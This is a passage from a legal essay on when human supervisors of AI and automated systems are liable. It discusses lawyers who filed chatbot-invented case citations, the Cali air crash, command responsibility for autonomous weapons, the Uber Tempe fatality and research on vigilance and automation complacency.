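Users often have more options than Selbst suggests, because they can take precautions against errors they cannot identify. A doctor can order a second test before an irreversible treatment. A financial adviser who cannot predict which of the software's trades will be disastrous can limit how much money it may move in a day. Selbst also treats the decision to use AI as already settled by the time the user has to act. In many jobs, though, a professional decides again with each patient or client whether to rely on the system, and she may know more about its failures than when she started using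 it.

Some errors also become visible if designers make a system's reasoning easier to inspect. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that Rich Caruana and colleagues built to be interpretable. From the hospital's records, it had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients noticed breathing problems early and received emergency treatment, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. A doctor who could see that the model lowered a patient's predicted risk because of asthma would have good reason to overrule it. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, Selbst notes, doctors would have had no idea whether to believe it.

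He accepts that users might learn over time which cases a system gets wrong, making more of its errors foreseeable. But he sees three obstacles: companies keep their systems' failures secret, systems trained on different local data may fail in different ways, and the technology changes faster than the law. These obstacles are serious in medicine and finance, but they have mattered much less in a profession whose mistakes with AI become public almost immediately.

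### How lawyers learned that chatbots invent cases

On 1 March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, two New York lawyers cited nonexistent court decisions in a filing for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years but was using ChatGPT for the first time. He had heard of it from his family and the press, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine". He later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

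The federal rules already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing anything, so Judge Castel did not have to decide in *Mata v. Avianca*, heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, whether a careful lawyer would have known in March 2023 that chatbots invent cases. Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and could not find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before the first filing or only before a later one, but Castel thought Schwartz should have spoken up either way. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the document, had checked it for style but not looked up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

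The first warning came on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and Schwartz understood this to mean that the court could not find them either. The lawyers nevertheless submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz claimed that until May he could not imagine that the program had invented several cases, but Castel did not believe him, given what had happened by then. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements, and added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge named as an author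 of the fake decisions.

News of *Mata* spread quickly among lawyers. In October 2023 the barristers' regulator for England and Wales described the case in a blog post. The solicitors' regulator warned about false but plausible AI output in November, and judges received similar guidance in December. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned its members that misleading a court with such output, even accidentally, would be incompetent and grossly negligent.

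In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp said in a High Court judgment that the risks of using AI for legal research were "now well known", and listed the guidance that had made them so. The case, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), concerned a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for her research, but later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's, just as they would check the work of a trainee.

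The court said that even if Forey had no access to textbooks or paid databases, this was only marginal mitigation, because she could have searched the National Archives' free website or gone to a law library. The law centre that had hired her was a charity with few staff and many cases. Its chief executive said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. That may have been a fair assumption at first, but the council's solicitor had written twice to say he couldn't find the cases. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and said the law centre's solicitors should have been shocked.

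Lawyers had to check their sources long before chatbots existed, so even a lawyer in 2023 who had never heard of invented citations was careless to cite a case he couldn't find. He didn't need to predict which citations would be false, because looking them all up would have exposed every fake. As the risk became better known between 2023 and 2025, more people had to act on it, and not having thought of it became a worse excuse. Sharp said that heads of chambers and managing partners must now take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers understand these duties, and that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

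The knowledge also spread unusually easily, because opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations and judges publish the results. When an AI system gives bad advice in a hospital or a bank, there is often no opponent looking for the mistake, and the company may prefer to keep it quiet. Supervisors there could use the same system for years without learning what kinds of errors it makes.

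### Rules that require actual knowledge

Some rules do not hold people responsible for what they merely should have known. One is the English law of contempt of court, which Sharp also considered. A lawyer who puts false material before a court commits contempt only if she knows it is false or does not honestly believe it is true, so negligence is not enough. Sharp saw two possible explanations for Forey's citations, and said that one of them, deliberately including fake cases, would be a clear contempt. The court did not accept Forey's explanation. But it decided that neither she nor a lawyer in a separate case should face contempt proceedings, as the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported.

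The litigation over American Airlines Flight 965 shows how much money can depend on this distinction. On 20 December 1995, the Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, at night through a mountain valley. The crew wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. But when they entered R into the flight computer, it selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the autopilot turned the plane east. The crew eventually noticed the error and turned back, but the plane was still descending and hit a mountain. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

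An international treaty, the Warsaw Convention, limited the compensation that families could claim unless the airline was guilty of "wilful misconduct". In 1997 a federal court in Florida ruled, without a trial, that the pilots' conduct met this test. In 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit overturned the ruling. It held that the families had to prove that the pilots actually knew that harm would probably result, and that a jury had to decide whether they did. It was not enough that careful pilots would have realised they were in danger. If these pilots honestly believed that they were still on a safe course, they were not guilty of wilful misconduct, however careless that belief was.

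American also sought contributions from Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation database, and Honeywell, which made the computer. In 2000 a jury assigned 75% of the ordinary fault to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell.

Actual-knowledge rules reward ignorance. The legal scholar Rebecca Williams warned a House of Lords committee, in evidence quoted by Giannini and Kwik, that people have an incentive not to find out what a machine-learning system is doing, because the less they know, the more liability they can deny. Constructive-knowledge rules remove much of this incentive. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as bad faith, as Castel did in *Mata*.

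Criminal negligence does not always require actual knowledge, but a court may demand more specific foresight than in a civil claim. Every machine can fail, and using one despite knowing this is not in itself a crime. Giannini and Kwik distinguish three levels of foresight: "this family might get killed", "I might hit a pedestrian" and "something might go wrong". They argue that users of AI will often have only the third, and that this may be too vague to justify a conviction.

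One of their examples is a driver who knows that his automated car performs worse in the rain and uses it in the rain anyway. They say he is aware of a risk, but not of any particular risk. That seems too generous to him. He knows when the car is less reliable and roughly what will happen if it fails, much as the owner of a car with bad brakes does. Their argument is stronger for another example, a car that malfunctions briefly because of a reflection off a rooftop.

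### Commanders and autonomous weapons

International criminal law has dealt for decades with the related problem of when to punish military commanders for crimes their troops committed without their orders. The commander must have known about the crimes, or been in a position where the law expected him to know, and must have failed to prevent or punish them. The wording of the knowledge test varies.

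The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could convict a commander who "had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. Its appeals judges interpreted this phrase in 2001 in the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed and tortured detainees. They held that a commander must already have had information that put him on notice. A general report that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, might be enough. But failing to look for information did not by itself make a commander guilty.

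The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is stricter for military commanders and more lenient for civilian superiors.

| Rule | Knowledge required | A superior who received no reports and never asked for any |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal, as interpreted in *Čelebići* | Knew or "had reason to know" | Generally not liable, because he had no information that put him on notice |
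| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | Knew or "should have known" | May be liable for failing to find out |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, other superiors | Knew or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes | Generally not liable, because he had no such information to disregard |

The same distinctions are useful for civilian supervisors. If three operators have told a manager of remotely monitored delivery vehicles that the vehicles are slow to brake at night, she has reason to know of the problem. If nobody has told her anything, she is at fault only under a rule that requires her to ask. Negligence law usually requires this when asking is easy and the danger is serious. Jan, similarly, had no information about stationary vehicles, so the case against him depends on a duty to find out.

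It is unclear whether command responsibility applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. The doctrine holds commanders responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. A weapon that misidentifies an ambulance as a tank has not committed a crime, because it is not a person and has no guilty mind. Commanders also have a duty to punish offenders, and they cannot punish a weapon. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may be guilty of a war crime, but he would be liable for his own act rather than under command responsibility.

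People who want to extend the doctrine argue that these weapons do the work of soldiers, so a commander should have to learn how they behave just as he has to learn how his troops behave. This reasonably describes a good commander, but it is harder to base a conviction on it, since criminal courts are supposed to interpret statutes narrowly. Treating the weapon's human operator as the subordinate does not always help either. An operator who neither knew nor intended that the weapon would attack an ambulance may not have committed a war crime, and the commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Giannini and Kwik note that writers in this area tend to favour requiring direct human control over the machine's decisions, in the hope that a person can then fairly be held responsible for them.

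## Whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm

A court decides whether the harm would have happened anyway by asking whether an attentive supervisor with the same view and controls would have had the time and means to prevent it. This hypothetical supervisor must have ordinary human reflexes, because almost every collision would look avoidable if they had perfect ones.

### Seconds and metres

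For a collision, the comparison comes down to an inequality. An attentive supervisor could have prevented it only if:

*time from first visible sign to impact > time to perceive, understand, decide and act + the machine's response time*

Suppose Paul's van had stood just beyond a bend and had come into view 100 metres ahead of Marta's car. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop. The driver would therefore have to start braking within the first 55 metres, which the car covers in 2.2 seconds. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds stops about 18 metres short of the van. A driver who needs three seconds, because she has to look up from a screen and work out what is happening, hits it at about 60 km/h.

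The point from which to measure the supervisor's reaction time is less obvious. In an ordinary car, the first sign of danger is the van itself. Jan's car usually braked for other vehicles, so in Jan's case the first sign was that the car had not started to slow down.

If the car normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking about 104 metres before a stationary vehicle. If it hasn't braked by then, Jan can tell that something is wrong, and he has less than a second to start reacting if he is to stop in time. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 5 metres per second squared, it starts at about 62 metres, and by then Jan cannot stop in time. A supervisor who waits for proof that the machine has failed can therefore be too late, even if he is watching closely.

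A court therefore has to decide how long an attentive supervisor would wait for the system to act before braking. If he brakes as early as he would in an ordinary car, he will avoid the van, but he will also override the system at every queue of traffic and gain little from having it. Giving the system a chance to act means he will sometimes hit something. The answer should depend partly on what the supervisor knew beforehand. Marta had read that the car might not brake for stationary vehicles, so she had no good reason to wait and see whether it would. Jan had not been told this, and a court that excused his ignorance might also have to excuse the second or two he lost by trusting the car.

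### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency. Its procedures required her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency.

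The SUV was on a test route that Vasquez had completed 73 times with the software driving. It was travelling at about 71 km/h and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres away; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
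| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", sometimes stationary and sometimes travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
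| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the SUV's path; registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes the wheel | Starts steering left, at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it had no record that she had been moving steadily across the road. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only after consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

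Uber's engineers had also limited what the software could do in an emergency. They worried that false alarms would make the SUV brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared. In this case it could not, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

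Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did nothing, the SUV missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

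### What Vasquez could have done

If Vasquez had been watching, she would probably have had enough time to stop. The NTSB considered the moment 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV reached the straight part of the road, 74 metres from the point of collision, and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. To stop in time from there, an attentive operator had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. An operator who saw Herzberg as soon as the radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have had 3.5 seconds to do so. The NTSB did not assume that Vasquez would have seen her then, because the SUV was still in a long curve and drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their own lane.

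The figure of 1.9 seconds seems low. The investigators appear to have subtracted the SUV's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The SUV needed about 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds at its speed, before Vasquez had to brake. She may not have needed to stop at all, since slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear in most of Volvo's simulations.

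Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than it looks in the SUV's video. Herzberg first becomes visible in the video about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look much harder to avoid, and Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But in a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at only 8 km/h and presumably knew that somebody would be there, so the test is better evidence of what was visible than of what an ordinary driver would have noticed.

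By the time Vasquez looked up, she could do almost nothing. Herzberg was about 18 metres ahead. Even if Vasquez had braked fully at that instant, which no driver can do, the SUV would have reached Herzberg's position at about 20 km/h. Vasquez started to steer about a second after looking up, which is a reasonable reaction time.

A court uses the first comparison because her alleged fault is that she looked away. If it counted only the time she had after looking up, every distracted supervisor could use the distraction as a defence, and a longer distraction would make that defence stronger.

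Her behaviour over the whole trip is more relevant to how serious her fault was than to whether she could have avoided the crash. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. If the last glance had been her only one, it would still have kept her from seeing Herzberg, but her lawyers could have called it a momentary lapse, like the one in *Beatty*.

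What she was looking at remains disputed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She told its investigators that she was using the SUV's tablet, which showed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's data did not support this. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. She would not have seen Herzberg in either case, but if she was reading her employer's messages while she was supposed to be watching the road, Uber would deserve more of the blame.

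### What Uber could have done

Uber had months, rather than seconds, to prevent the harm. When Vasquez began her training, the company put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier, and that using one operator allowed it to put more vehicles on the road. GM's Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019).

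The NTSB found that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would also have reminded the first to keep watching. The reminder would probably have helped more, since few people would watch television for half an hour with a colleague sitting beside them.

Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

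The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, and a federal statute bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages.

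When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, stopped suppressing braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. An injured person's lawyers could use such changes to argue that Uber had practical alternatives in March 2018, although American evidence rules restrict the use of later repairs to prove negligence.

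### From negligent homicide to endangerment

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to KTNV, that felony carried a prison sentence of at least a year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

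According to WSIU, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road, while the defence lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He said that Uber shared the blame, and that putting her in the vehicle without a second employee had made a crash inevitable. This is a good argument against Uber but a weaker defence of Vasquez, who was better placed than anyone to know how little she was watching the road.

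Because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment instead of negligent homicide, nobody had to prove what an attentive operator would have seen or how quickly she would have braked. Under Arizona law, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, so at trial the prosecution would have had to prove that Vasquez's inattention caused Herzberg's death. Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anybody dies. In return for a lighter sentence, Vasquez accepted recklessness, a more culpable state of mind than criminal negligence.

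### Sudden emergencies

A supervisor who looks up in time may still choose badly. Civil courts allow for sudden emergencies much as the California manslaughter instruction does. The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats an emergency as one of the circumstances that determine what reasonable care requires, so some American states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction about it.

Like Marta, Vasquez could not rely on this allowance, because she had only a second to act as a result of looking down. It is harder to say whether a failure of automation is unexpected for a supervisor who was watching. A prosecutor could argue that it cannot be, because the supervisor's job is to expect it. Uber employed Vasquez because the software might fail. Her training covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and the closed-course exercises used motorised dummies. She and other operators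 told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

Even a professional supervisor should sometimes get an allowance for the time it takes to recognise a sudden danger. A pilot trains for engine failure and may still need a few seconds to recognise one. A court should expect a trained operator to brake without having to think about it, but training does not give the operator more time to act. The allowance should be greatest when the machine causes the danger, for example by swerving towards oncoming traffic, because the supervisor may have had no visible warning.

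### A grace period fixed in advance

All these tests require a court to reconstruct, long afterwards, what happened in a few seconds, and two juries could reach different answers. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislatures to settle more of the question beforehand. Their 2023 paper, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, proposes a state statute that distinguishes four operating modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to the human. Without such rules, they argue, manufacturers could use the complexity of the interaction between human and machine to avoid compensating people who deserve it.

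The proposal relies on a legal fiction, the "computer driver", which would owe other road users the same care as an attentive human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would be responsible. The injured person would not have to prove a software defect, which can require expensive experts.

AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* quotes Koopman's summary of the rules for transferring responsibility, under which the computer has the duty of care while it is steering. That duty can return to the human if the computer requests a takeover or the human ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system, but in both cases the human first gets a ten-second "safe harbor". *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) provides draft statutory language under which the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law for a specified part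 of the takeover period.

At 90 km/h, a car travels 250 metres in ten seconds. Marta looked at her screen for eight seconds. If a monitoring system had warned her the moment she looked down, she would still have been within the grace period when her car hit the van, and Paul's family would have had a claim against the manufacturer for the computer driver's failure to brake.

Besides the grace period, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) includes a duty to intervene when it is reasonable that a person would know to do so. This could lead to the odd result that Jan might have had to act because he saw the van, while Marta might be protected because she saw nothing. A court could avoid this by asking what Marta would have known if she had been watching, but then the ten-second grace period would protect her much less. Koopman's other main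 requirement, effective driver monitoring, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because there would be fewer drivers like Marta if cars quickly detected when their drivers looked away.

Any fixed number of seconds will also be wrong for some people. Ten seconds is much longer than an alert driver needs to brake, and it may be too short for a driver who has been asleep. Lawmakers accept similar inaccuracy in speed limits and blood alcohol limits because people can know in advance what is allowed. The main drawback is that the rule would sometimes excuse a driver who could easily have prevented a death. This is easier to accept if the manufacturer compensates the family, and the rule covers only civil fault, so a prosecutor could still ask what the driver was doing.

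*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) asks Congress to establish a duty of care for computer drivers and let the states apply their own liability law. It also warns against the "moral crumple zone", a term Elish coined for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails.

### How people judge avoidability afterwards

Judges and jurors already know that the crash happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects such judgments. They asked participants whether a city should take precautions to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group decided at an imaginary administrative hearing before any flood, while another considered parallel evidence at an imaginary trial after a flood had caused damage. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most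 of the second group thought the city was negligent not to have taken them. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group went through a procedure designed to reduce hindsight bias, but it made no significant difference.

The experiment was about judging whether harm was foreseeable, but hindsight probably also distorts judgments of whether someone could have reacted in time. Anyone who watches the Tempe video knows that a woman is about to appear from the left, and looks for her there. Vasquez would have had to notice Herzberg without knowing that she was coming.

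People also tend to blame the human more than the machine. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might fail to hold manufacturers to adequate safety standards, and that legislation might be needed instead.

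In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined whether people blame a driver less if she was less able to respond. They recruited 250 people with driving licences online through Prolific and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car drives itself successfully for a long time and then asks the driver to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one version she is fully attentive. In the other four she has been distracted, either briefly or for a long time, by the entertainment system or her own thoughts. Participants rated her awareness, her ability to take control and each party's responsibility from 0 to 100.

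| Question | Estimate from the regression model (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Did distraction reduce Robyn's perceived awareness? | Yes: −30.9 (−34.9 to −25.8) |
| Did distraction increase her responsibility? | Yes, but imprecisely measured: 10.2 (0.3 to 21.5) |
| Did her perceived ability to take control affect her responsibility? | No clear effect: 0.07 per point of ability (−0.07 to 0.23) |
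| Did it matter whether the distraction was intentional? | No clear effect: −4.4 (−10.3 to 1.9) |
| How responsible was the manufacturer, compared with Robyn? | Much less: −55.6 (−70.4 to −36.2) |

Participants recognised that Robyn was less able to avoid the crash but did not blame her less, which Beckers and colleagues call a mismatch. A court would often do the same. Vasquez could do almost nothing to prevent the collision after she looked up, but that is no defence because she had caused her own inability. Participants who blamed Robyn when she was reading the news may have reasoned this way, as many of them wrote that she should have been supervising the car.

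Participants' treatment of the daydreaming driver is more troubling. A driver can decide not to read the news, but she cannot simply decide that her mind will never wander, and long periods of uneventful monitoring make it more likely to. Participants who blame both drivers equally are expecting a level of attention that people may be unable to sustain. The evidence is not conclusive, though. As printed in the paper, the long-daydream story describes Robyn as inattentive for "a few seconds", the same as in the short one, which may partly explain why duration made no clear difference. The stories also did not specify how many seconds Robyn had to take over, so participants could not apply the inequality, and the title's claim that drivers could not reasonably avoid these crashes depends on other research about takeovers.

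These participants resemble jurors only in part. Both are ordinary members of the public, and most of the participants had little or no experience of partial automation, which is probably true of many juries too. But the participants' median age was 25. They read a few sentences, answered alone, and rated "responsibility" in a sense that deliberately combined its legal, causal and moral meanings. Jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions on causation and have to persuade one another. Jurors may have the same first instinct as the participants, but evidence about the manufacturer can change their minds, as it presumably did in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned part of the fault to Tesla.

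Supervisors judge their own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Depending on their group, an AI system gave them six, four, two or one action to choose from. They could also reject every action, but rarely did. Participants with a single option made better decisions, because in the first nine situations the AI always left a correct action available, but they felt much less responsible than the other groups. The number of options explained roughly a third of the variation in how responsible people felt (Kruskal–Wallis H = 98.87, p < .001), though the groups with two and six options did not differ significantly.

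The tenth situation was designed so that every available action led to a crash. Participants who had been given a choice still rated themselves more responsible for the crash than those who had not, so a supervisor's feeling of responsibility is also poor evidence that the harm was avoidable.

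## How well people monitor machines that rarely fail

A court compares Marta with an attentive driver, who has to keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how long people can do this. Most of their results are discouraging, although people do better in some conditions than others.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments in which British military personnel watched a clock-like device. Its pointer normally moved one step at a time, and they had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the more double steps they missed, and the more slowly they reported the rest. These were the first major laboratory studies of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

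According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, the decline in vigilance was robust after the first half hour. Mackworth could reduce or eliminate it by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, and an owner's manual's instruction to watch the road at all times is little more than that kind of urging.

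The review also reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75%. In another, it fell from about 67% to slightly above 50% over two hours, and in the third, it fell from about 72% to about the same level in 80 minutes. People in these experiments still caught more than half the signals at the end, but a supervisor who misses even a quarter of a machine's dangerous failures is a weak safeguard.

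Rare signals are also harder to catch. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the others. People caught a smaller share of the larger discs when these appeared less often. Even at the lowest rate, 2% of the rows contained one, or about 36 an hour.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure about. Their attention may also lapse because they are daydreaming, looking elsewhere or falling asleep. The last explanation is the most relevant to Marta. A van 200 metres ahead on a straight road is easy to see and recognise, so if a driver misses it, their attention has probably lapsed.

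### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of people who, unlike Mackworth's subjects, were checking a machine that did the watching. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to notice when the routine missed one.

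The routine either caught the same percentage of malfunctions throughout, high or low, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching its failures if its reliability was constant. This was the first experimental evidence of what automation complacency does to performance. (People who make decisions with software show a related tendency, automation bias, which is to accept its output over other evidence.)

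When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This counts against Marta, whose only task was monitoring until she started looking for a song. It also counts against Uber, which had one operator in Tempe both watch the road and record events, even though Parasuraman and colleagues had shown 25 years earlier that people monitor automation worse when they have other work to do.

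However, a 30-minute session is too short to show that people can give a machine their undivided attention for a two-hour drive, and Mackworth's results suggest that many cannot.

### Watching the hazard and hitting it anyway

Jan saw the van from 200 metres away and waited for the car to brake. In three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found that this mistake is quite common (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed two of those experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

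Each driver supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was actually driven by a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 70 km/h without any trouble. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object about 60 metres ahead, either a car-shaped balloon or a garbage bag. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. With the same reaction time and braking as in Marta's case, a driver needs about 56 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so there was just enough room to stop. The driver could also steer around the object.

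Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers had told all 76 before the drive that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, for example because of an object in the lane. Sixty had received classroom training. Reminders during the drive kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

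A driver can therefore watch the road without understanding that he has to act. This weakens the argument that a driver who has read a specific warning will brake as soon as he sees a stationary vehicle. Some of these drivers had heard such a warning before setting off and still waited for the car to act.

A prosecutor could reply that 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, so most people can do it. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but drivers gave their ratings after the event, when those who had just swerved around the object had good reason to report low trust.

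It is also unclear how much of the 28% was due to automation. None of the 76 drove manually, and a few might have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead even if they had been driving. Some may also have worried less about a crash on a test track, with a safety driver behind them, than on a public road.

### How supervision changes over weeks

Marta had used her system for two years. No experiment has run that long, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have recorded volunteers driving for a month at a time. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take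 both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

Attention does not always decline gradually, though. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups, 29 people in all, who used different versions of Pilot Assist. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, recruited because they drove a lot on highways, was highly distracted from the start. These drivers ate, groomed, used electronics or did something similar more than 30% of the time they had the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

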